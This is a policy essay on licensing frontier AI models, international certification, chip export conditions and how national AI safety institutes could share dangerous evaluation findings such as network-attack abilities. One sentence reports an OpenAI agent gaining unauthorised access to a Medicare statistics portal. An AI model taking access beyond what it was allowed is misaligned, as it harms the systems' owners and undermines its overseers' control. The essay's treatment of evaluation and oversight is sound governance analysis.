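A regulator has to decide whether to permit training based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Belfield suggests that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. It would cover the model's expected abilities, the security of the site and plans for testing. Halting a harmless run that uses 20,000 chips would cost about $29 million a month, at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. If the regulator lets a dangerous run continue, it can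 still refuse the model's release, unless someone steals the weights first. Security is therefore especially important at this stage, and in 2024 it was poor. Belfield wrote that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs.

An official who doubts the evidence for a release can do more than approve or refuse it. Belfield's regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data.

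Chips and weights need different export controls. Chips pass through customs, but a developer could send the weights of the 800-gigabyte model in the earlier examples abroad in about two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An export licence for weights therefore works only if the developer keeps the weights secure and applies honestly.

### What the law requires now

Governments already license chip exports. The US Commerce Department decides on applications to send advanced chips to China and some other destinations, based mainly on the chip's performance, where it is going and who will use it. A January 2025 rule would have extended licensing to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May 2025 the department announced it would rescind the rule. American policy also promotes exports. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive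 Orders* describes a programme, created in July 2025, to spread complete packages of American AI technology worldwide.

The European Union does not license models. A developer that meets its duties can start selling without prior approval, and the European Commission can intervene if it finds a problem. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw it from the market.

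China comes closer to licensing releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public.

American developers need no federal licence to train or release a model. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*. A White House meeting with the major companies in August produced another voluntary framework.

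The bills before Congress differ in how easily the government could stop a model. The best documented is a discussion draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. It would license neither models nor evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

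Under this draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The government would have to prove this in court (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In a licensing system, the burden of proof falls instead on the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. A test in which a model breaks into a simulated network six times out of ten might justify refusing a licence, but it would not prove that a billion-dollar attack was imminent.

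*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals sensible but promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It sets a federal minimum standard and treats AI systems that build their own successors as a new category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three other representatives announced a SAFE AI Act the same day. Congress has passed none of these bills.

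California may act sooner. A report commissioned by its governor recommends giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect has promised to start work on the report's recommendations in January.

Countries that mainly buy AI are also writing rules. Australia announced in November that it would legislate in early 2027 for a dedicated AI safety regulator, rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of frontier models. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) traces the plan to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal.

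### One model in three countries

Suppose a company in country A rents 20,000 chips in country B for 52 days to train the model from the earlier example, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company hopes to sell the model in country C. Country A regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as California does, and country C regulates those trained with more than 10²⁵, as the EU does. Country B has no law on AI models, but its data-centre operators must report any customer that uses more than 10 million chip-hours in three months.

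The run takes 25 million chip-hours, so the operator reports it to B's government, which has no authority over the company. A has that authority, but the run is below its threshold, so nobody tells A about it. C must receive a notice only if the company plans to sell there. If the company decides to sell there only after training, B is the only government that knows about the run while it is under way, and B has no rules for models.

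Before the sale, the problem is duplicated testing. A's safety institute has already tested the model by agreement, the company has paid an auditor to test it, and C's regulator also wants an independent evaluation. The three evaluators may each spend weeks on hacking tests and get different scores because they use different tools.

Both problems would shrink if a few records crossed borders:

| Record | From | To | What the recipient can check |
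| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip serial numbers and licence conditions | Country that exported the chips | B | Whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be |
| Customer's identity and chip-hours | B | A and C | Whether the company's compute figure is plausible |
| Test results, settings and elicitation effort | A | C | Which tests C needs to repeat |
| Hash of the tested weights | A | C | Whether the version on sale is the one A tested |
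| Incidents and newly discovered abilities | C | A and B | Whether to review their own decisions |

These records contain no weights or code, but a list of customers and their chip-hours is commercially sensitive. The hash matters because a developer can keep training a model after the tests, and A's results may not apply to the new version.

Suppose the company tells C that it used only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 6 million chip-hours, a quarter of what B recorded. The company might have a good explanation, because experiments and abandoned runs don't count towards the legal total. C would have no reason to question the company's figure without B's record, but it should ask for the job logs before it accuses anyone.

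Now suppose the figure was accurate, but three months after the release C's institute finds that the model can break into company networks. C can order the company to stop selling the model there, but the order doesn't affect the release in A, and the chips in B can go on serving the model to customers elsewhere. Each government decides for itself, so the three would need to agree in advance that a withdrawal in one country prompts a review in the others.

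### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed closing such gaps by holding every country's oversight to a common minimum. An international body would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them, and would certify the country as a whole rather than its companies or their models. Other countries would refuse imports that involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says a few major countries could start the scheme.

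In one version, a certified country would license models above roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent chips to an unlicensed company. In the example, the operator in B would have had to check for a licence from A before training started, so A would have known about the run from the beginning. The thresholds would need to rise, as the paper expects, because a data centre with 1,000 H100s could now reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

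Countries could also be required to impose the trade restrictions in order to keep their own certificates. International agreements are often weakly enforced because punishing a violator takes political effort, and each government would prefer that another make it. Under this condition, a government would instead have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left, others might follow, and the restrictions could become voluntary again or disappear.

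National regulators would do the inspections, so the international body would learn few of the developers' secrets. It would also have trouble judging whether a country's regulator had done a good job, because it couldn't see most of what the regulator saw. Countries without enough technical staff could ask the body to monitor companies for them, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

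The import ban is the weakest part of the scheme because it would cover goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and a machine part looks the same whichever coding assistant its designers used. Governments could more easily restrict the sale of the model itself. The paper argues that trade law probably permits such restrictions if they protect safety or security and don't discriminate arbitrarily. Published audits would help a government defend a ban by showing that it had applied the same test to its allies. The scheme also excludes military and intelligence projects, so it would not cover a rival state's secret programme.

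### How well the aviation and banking comparisons hold up

The proposal borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits countries against them, but individual states decide how to respond to a bad result. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries meet the standards, and can ban airlines from countries that don't. Decisions can also spread from one country to another. When Britain stopped flights to Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after a Russian airliner crashed, other governments could weigh its reasons and decide for themselves.

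These bans work because an aircraft has to land somewhere. A customer in C can use a model hosted in another country or download its weights, so C has much less control over AI at its border. Aviation regulators also get clearer feedback, because a crash is obvious. A poor AI evaluation may go unnoticed until somebody uses the ability it missed. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers. But aircraft and navigation improved greatly over those 75 years, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

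The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on "grey" or "black" lists. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is fairly good evidence that outside pressure can change laws, but much weaker evidence that money laundering has fallen, which the paper notes is difficult to measure. The task force therefore also assesses 11 practical outcomes to see whether the laws work.

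An AI certificate could have the same weakness, because confirming that a country has an evaluation law is easier than confirming that its evaluators would notice a dangerous model. The certifying body could test the evaluators directly by giving every national institute the same model with a deliberately hidden ability and seeing which ones found it. It would have to repeat the test often, because if the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in the three years after a certificate is issued.

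### Recognising licences or withholding chips

Governments could do some of this without a new international body. Under mutual recognition, countries would accept each other's licences without reassessing the models. China already treats foreign flight-crew licences as valid if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum.

This is harder for AI because countries don't regulate the same models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions covered similar subjects but differed on almost everything else. Only the EU and South Korea defined the models they regulate by a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. Most relied on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. A model that needs approval in C may therefore fall outside A's law, in which case C has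 no licence from A to recognise.

Recognising evidence would be more practical. C could accept A's hacking tests for one exact version of the model, repeat a few of them, and still make its own decision. This would avoid most of the duplicated work without requiring C to adopt A's view of acceptable risk.

Mutual recognition doesn't help with B, which has no model licences to recognise. But B wants chips, and the exporting countries have a lot of influence because so few countries make the chips and the equipment used to produce them. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if their oversight met agreed standards, which could include reporting who rents the chips.

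Exporters keep that influence after the first delivery because AI hardware becomes outdated quickly. If world computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a country that receives no new chips will have 38% of its original share after one year and 15% after two. But its existing chips will still run, and enough of them could train a dangerous model. Exporters could also offer an intermediate option, such as chips that users can't easily connect into a large cluster.

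Conditional exports give B a reason to report what happens in its data centres, and shared evidence helps C decide what to allow on its market. Neither method protects C from false reports, so both depend on the checks described in earlier sections.

### Would a foreign regulator accept an American audit?

The United States is relying on private auditors for much of this evidence. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. They have since accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company will form a safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies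 aim to have held a board-level review by then. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Avani Desai asked who would audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair because each company chooses its own auditor. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

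A planned industry body might answer it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce its rules (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US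 government's AI institute.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokers to join. The Authority would begin without supervision or compulsory membership.

A regulator in the EU or Australia could still use an American audit as evidence. It would want to know who chose and paid the auditor, which version of the model the auditor tested and with what access, and what the company removed from the report. It should also be able to question the auditor and repeat some of the tests. It would learn very little from a summary showing only that a company complied with its own internal standards, because it might consider those standards too low. Foreign regulators are more likely to accept the Authority's work if they can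 help write its standards, or if their own governments accredit the auditors.

### Protecting the largest companies

Large developers can afford licences and audits more easily than small ones, and may support rules that keep competitors out. Two of the contributors to the certification proposal worked at Microsoft, and three of the largest developers are designing the Standards Authority. People quoted by 李 said that developers of open-weight models may struggle to help set its standards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller American companies have already objected to the government's voluntary testing framework, whose details officials kept private.

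Belfield replies that a compute threshold exempts nearly all small companies, and that compliance would cost a frontier developer a small fraction of what it spends on a training run. This argument is convincing for licences that apply only to very large models, but less so when the biggest developers decide what counts as a frontier model or who may audit one. Governments could reduce that problem by publishing the rules and giving other groups real votes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members.

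### Losing control to other countries

A country that needs a certificate to buy chips has less freedom to write its own laws. Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement could attract the same complaint as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the agreement. China might too, although Belfield points out that current controls already deny China advanced chips and certification would offer a way to regain access.

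The certification scheme makes real concessions by letting countries choose their own legal methods and keep foreign inspectors away from their companies, but the countries with the most advanced AI would still have the most influence over the standards. Similarly, the small group of rich countries that founded the Financial Action Task Force wrote rules that many others later had to follow. A country that only imports AI would have a stronger reason to accept the standards if it had a vote on them and could appeal against losing its certificate.

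### Moving to a country with weaker rules

Strict licensing might push developers to move to what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Such a country would still need chips from abroad, and exporters could refuse to supply it. Developers who moved there would also want customers in large markets, and would still have to satisfy those countries' rules before selling there.

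This reply is strongest for a commercial developer that needs tens of thousands of new chips every year. It doesn't work for a government project with no foreign customers, or for a developer that rents chips remotely through a company in a certified country. To prevent such rentals, cloud providers would have to identify the people behind each account, which few laws now require. If the United States applied strict conditions alone, some buyers might turn to Chinese chips, though Huawei can't yet supply nearly as many as Nvidia.

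### Weights that nobody can recall

If a regulator discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the developer can add safeguards or switch the model off. Once the developer has published the weights, the EU can fine the developer and order it to stop distributing them, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

Monitoring compute hardly helps after publication. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 800-gigabyte example model would fit on two ordinary eight-chip servers. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 would shrink the model to 200 gigabytes, which fits on one. No proposed registry or power meter would detect a criminal group renting a single server.

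Regulators therefore need stronger evidence before they let a developer publish weights than before they let it sell access. Under the decision rule in the previous section, if publishing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one, officials should refuse publication when they think there is more than about a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. They could also require a few months of hosted use by customers first, which would reveal some abilities that the tests missed while the developer could still withdraw the model.

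Supporters of open-weight models reply that publication lets small companies and poorer countries run the models without depending on a foreign supplier, and lets any government test them without asking permission. These benefits are a good argument against banning open weights in general, but not against testing the most capable models before publication.

A licence also binds only developers whose governments enforce it. If A restricted a closed model because of its hacking ability, a developer elsewhere might publish a similar one about four months later, based on the recent average gap. The restriction would still be useful if companies and public services used those months to fix their networks.

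## What safety institutes would need in order to share information

A few months' head start helps other governments only if they hear about the danger. If an institute in one country finds that an unreleased model can break into company networks, other governments need to learn what it found and how certain it is before criminals get that model or a similar one. The institutes can compare methods through their international network, but its public documents don't specify when a member should share a finding like this.

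### Ten members and a loose mandate

The Network grew out of a statement that governments signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding members, which met in San Francisco that November, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy also signed the Seoul statement, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) records that the United States later announced Kenya as the final member instead. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

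The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and helping other countries take part. It qualifies each one with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it does not commit members to sharing their findings. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published shortly before the San Francisco meeting, described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions.

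In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and adopted the current name, which replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus on the science of testing and announces that Britain has become the Network's coordinator. The membership had not changed when the institutes met in Seoul in July 2026.

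Members give different reasons for taking part. The British minister responsible for AI said the Network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute, CAISI, takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both aims are compatible with joint work on statistics and prompts, but they could conflict if a British official wanted to warn a third country about an American company's unreleased product.

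China is the most important country outside the Network. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government, and suggested giving individual Chinese researchers or university centres a lower grade of membership. Such an arrangement would now be hard to reconcile with CAISI's stated aim. Members can still test Chinese open-weight models and compare results, but they have no Chinese counterpart in the Network to ask about a model that a Chinese developer hasn't released.

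### Methods are public, findings mostly aren't

The Network's sharing of methods is well documented. Its members have run joint tests and published common guidance, and the British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

Much less is public about confidential findings. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement describes experts from across the US government taking part and commenting, but doesn't mention foreign institutes. The two institutes may well share more in private than they disclose, since the public wouldn't see exchanges that stayed confidential.

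Events in April 2026 show how uneven governments' knowledge can be. The British institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it was the first model to finish the 32-step network attack described earlier, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Britain had already acted on the results when the institute published them. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. German officials could read the British report once it was published, but there is no public record of whether they learned anything sooner.

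### Sorting information by the harm a leak could do

The most detailed public proposal for deciding what to share comes from Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, considered what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the Network. An institute first asks whether sharing would help to build consensus, trust or technical capacity. If so, it asks two questions about the risks:

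- Is the information proprietary, or could sharing it create a national security risk?
- Could it help someone build more capable AI or misuse an existing model?

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is clearly yes, it withholds the information from the group for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It decides unclear cases one by one.

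| Decision | Information |
| --- | --- |
| Share by default | Lessons from setting up an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Preliminary research; detailed test methods; forecasts of capabilities and risks; results of tests on released models; pre-deployment results once the model is out |
| Withhold from the group | Pre-deployment results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

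Detailed test methods are in the middle row because a good method for bringing out a dangerous ability also helps criminals use it. Forecasts are there too, because an estimate that a model will soon be useful for a particular crime might encourage somebody to steal the model.

The framework gives institutes a sensible starting point, but it was written from the viewpoint of the two institutes with the most information to share. It discusses the harm from leaks at length and gives much less space to the harm a country could suffer if nobody warned it of a danger. It also sorts information into broad categories, even though a single test result can contain a main finding that is safe to share, a commercial secret and instructions for an attack. Thurnherr recommends dividing the categories further.

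The Canadian institute's 2026 guidance deals with this by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada divides the audience into the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and developers. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and a developer may need everything, including the exact weakness to fix. When evaluators can't release a dangerous set of questions, they can still describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps write harmless examples.

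Canada would trust the Network with more information than Thurnherr would. It lists the Network's members among the institutions that could receive methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, as long as the transfer is secure. Thurnherr would be more cautious with detailed methods and would not share any pre-release results with the group. The underlying question is whether all ten members can protect secrets equally well, and neither proposal offers a way to check.

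### One finding, before and after release

Suppose a developer gives its home institute a new model 30 days before release, the period in the voluntary American arrangement. By day 10, the evaluators have found that the model can take over a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts by combining two previously unknown flaws in a widely used remote-access program. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 40% to 89%, but even 40% is alarming. If other governments are told that day, they have 20 days to prepare before the release.

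The institute can divide the finding into parts and send each to the people who can act on it. This is one way of doing so:

| Part of the finding | Before release | After release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two software flaws | The program's maker at once; other countries' cyber agencies when a fix is ready | The public, once users have had time to install the fix |
| How serious the ability is | The developer and home government at once; a partner institute if the developer agrees; other members in a general warning | The public |
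| Score, settings and elicitation effort | The developer; a partner institute if the developer agrees | All members in full; the public in summary |
| Prompts and tools that brought out the ability | The developer; cleared staff at the partner institute | Members that will repeat the test |
| A way past the safeguards | The developer | Members under strict controls; the public, if ever, only after a fix |
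| Private test tasks | Nobody else | One partner, to check the result |
| Weights and training methods | Nobody | Nobody |

The institute can share the software flaws fastest because they are not the AI developer's secret. It can report them to the software's maker without saying that a model found them, much as security researchers report flaws they find themselves. This would protect companies in every country from this attack, but the model might later find other flaws.

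Institutes could issue a general warning that models able to attack remote-access software may be available within weeks, and that companies should install updates quickly. The warning wouldn't name the model, but only a few developers could have built it, and a warning just before an expected launch would probably identify the developer. Institutes could make the developer harder to guess by issuing a short assessment every month, whether or not they had found anything.

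The developer should hear the results first, because it can still change the product. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic gave government testers early versions of its safeguards, non-public configurations and internal security information in 2025, and changed its defences in response to their findings. A partner institute could also use the 20 days to repeat the test with its own tools. If it got two successes in ten instead of seven, both institutes would know to check their settings before either briefed a minister.

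Most of the case for secrecy disappears once a model is on sale. On 1 December 2026, the British institute published tests of three OpenAI models that were already available. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network built without a deliberate way in, unlike the network in the test of Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. The summary states that the evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. A government that passes such a result to another has to include that caveat, because without it a minister could easily conclude that anybody with an account can break into a well-designed network.

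If the developer plans to publish the weights, the dates in the table come too late. Other governments need the main finding, and some time to check it, before the developer publishes.

### Permission to pass it on

An institute needs legal authority to give a company's confidential information to a foreign government. American officials can face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authority. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities under an arrangement that adequately protects it, but this provision may not cover an institute that only advises its government, such as Australia's. The recipient also needs to be able to refuse freedom-of-information requests for what it receives, or a journalist or competitor could get a document that the sender had kept secret at home.

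Most institutes test unreleased models by agreement, so they also need the developer's consent to share the results. Asking for it after a worrying result would be too late, because the developer would have reason to delay. The testing agreement could instead list the partner institutes in advance and specify what each may receive and when. It could also give the developer perhaps 48 hours to remove trade secrets about how it built the model, without allowing it to withhold the evaluators' findings.

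The alternative to consent is a duty to disclose, but existing duties mostly cover incidents. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The EU and California also have incident rules. In the example, nothing has happened outside a laboratory, so the finding probably wouldn't count as an incident under most of these rules. The 72-hour warnings in Anthropic's draft bill would go to the US Commerce Department, and the published accounts mention no provision for other countries. A law that covered serious test results and allowed the receiving agency to tell named allies would close this gap.

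Export law can override both the institute and the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred anyone who wasn't an American national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies as well as cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days earlier. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The government lifted them less than three weeks after imposing them, although it first restored access to Mythos 5 only for selected American organisations. Exempting the staff of named government institutes would prevent a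 sudden order from stopping a joint test halfway through.

### People, systems and paperwork

Some findings come from tests that use classified information, such as how a state's hackers work. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Only people with the right security clearance can read the results, and a foreign institute may have nobody whose clearance the sender recognises. Adan and colleagues would have institutes share methods for testing national security risks only if their governments already share intelligence. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States do so through the Five Eyes alliance, but the other six members do not belong to it.

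Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem. When they write a secret report, they often also write a less sensitive version that they can send to people without clearance. An institute could do the same on day 10. The finding that a new model can probably take over poorly defended networks may be unclassified even if the test tasks are secret.

The parties also need a secure system for moving documents. Adan and colleagues suggest that the Network set up protected channels like those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange reports about suspicious payments. Some material should stay at the institute that holds it. A visiting evaluator could read transcripts there and take away only notes that the host had checked.

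Members could agree on a standard one-page report for urgent findings. It would identify the exact model version, give the success rate with its uncertainty interval, and record whether the safeguards were on and how hard the evaluators had tried. Following the Canadian guidance, it would also disclose any conflict of interest. The sender should also list what was left out, because a recipient who mistakes a shortened report for a complete one may think the evaluators looked for other dangers and found none.

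Every member government needs a named official, with a deputy, who has the authority to read an urgent finding and alert a minister at any hour. When a result reaches the institute's San Francisco office at six on a Friday evening, it is already Saturday morning in Tokyo. CAISI is the official point of contact for American industry, and Britain coordinates the Network, but neither role fills this need. The British coordinator could keep the list of names without seeing the findings.

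A Network with more formal duties might need a permanent secretariat. *Safer together*, a 2024 article from the think tank The Future Society, compares three ways to host one. Rotating the secretariat among members would share influence, but it would lose experience each time the host changed. A single host country would offer stability but look biased. An international organisation such as the OECD would bring legal protections and wider legitimacy, but its procedures might be too slow for a finding with 20 days left to run. For urgent findings, direct contact between institutes is probably better than any of these.

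### What the bilateral agreements provide

The institutes cooperate most closely in pairs. In April 2024, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes, promising to share information, work together on research and consider exchanging staff. CSIS also lists an American dialogue with the EU's AI Office on developing evaluation tools, and British partnerships with Canada and France.

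The agreement between Britain and the United States has produced results, including joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. But memoranda like this usually record governments' intentions and can't be enforced in court. Events in autumn 2026 showed how much the British institute's access depended on American goodwill.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a major model had bypassed the institute, and that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had checked them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security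 Institute tests* (2026).

The US government dropped the request in October after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

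A request for Washington to go first can be reasonable, since a government may want to know what a domestic company has built before an ally does. The harm depends on how long the second institute has to wait. If American checks took 25 of the 30 days, Britain would have five left. For comparison, METR needs at least one or two weeks for its standard tests. A better agreement would let both institutes start on the same day or guarantee the second one a minimum period.

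Developers can help by signing parallel agreements with different institutes. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both the American and British institutes to test its frontier models and their safeguards. If each institute has its own access, neither has to get the company's secrets from the other. They still need permission to compare results, which is a much smaller request.

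### Borrowing from finance and cyber security

Financial supervisors routinely exchange commercially sensitive information across borders. Since 2002, more than 120 securities regulators have signed a multilateral memorandum run by their international organisation, IOSCO. If a trader in one country manipulates shares in another, regulators can ask each other for bank records, brokerage records and the names of an account's real owners.

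Before a regulator can join the agreement, other members check that its country's laws allow it to obtain the specified records and hand them over. Signatories can use what they receive only for agreed purposes, and generally need consent before passing it on. They can refuse a request on grounds of national interest, but not merely because the conduct under investigation would be legal in their own country.

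The entry check is the part most worth copying. Each AI institute could state publicly whether it can lawfully receive a foreign company's secrets, keep them from disclosure and share its own findings, and the others could verify the answers. The rule about conduct that is legal at home is also useful because AI laws differ so much between countries. Institutes could agree to share a dangerous result even when the model is legal in the sender's country.

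Securities regulators can compel a bank to produce records, while most AI institutes depend on companies that could stop cooperating. Financial regulators also tend to request information about trades that have already happened. An AI institute would have to volunteer information that nobody else knew to ask for, so an agreement modelled on finance would need to require institutes to issue warnings as well as answer requests.

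Cyber-security teams have a simpler tool, the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender marks each document with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share it, and the recipient has to ask before sharing it further. The current version has four colours and a stricter form of amber. The last column shows how institutes might apply them to the finding in the example.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
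| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | A way past the safeguards |
| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Prompts, tools and transcripts |
| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | Advice for power companies and hospitals |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community | The general warning |
| Clear | Anyone | The headline result after release |

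Institutes could adopt these labels immediately, because many government cyber agencies already use them. Each page can carry its own label, which suits a finding that an institute has divided into parts. But the labels have no legal force, and they restrict only who may see a document, not how a reader may use it. The EU's AI Office could receive an amber report on a model, keep it within the office and use it to open an investigation of the developer.

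Institutes would therefore have to combine the two, using a colour to show who may see the information and a written limit on its use, as in finance. The limit can't require a regulator to ignore a danger. It could allow the AI Office to order its own test based on a shared finding, but forbid the office from using the finding itself as evidence for a fine.

### Leaks and the trust of developers

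Each additional recipient adds a chance of a leak. If every institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking a particular finding, sending it to the nine other members would create a risk of:

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

Sending it to two partners would create a risk of about 4%. These figures are illustrative, and a break-in at a system that all the members shared could expose everything at once. They still show why an institute might send the headline to nine partners and the prompts to two.

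Thurnherr points out that a rival developer could learn from a leaked result which line of research is worth pursuing. This is a stronger objection to sharing how a model gained an ability than to sharing that it has one, which customers will discover within weeks. Institutes can also trace leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a sensitive document.

Developers can object more effectively, because they can stop volunteering their models. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to make testing agreements if they expect the results to be shared widely. The home institute would then lose its own access and have nothing to share. The danger is greatest where a recipient is also a regulator, or where its government has a competing company to promote.

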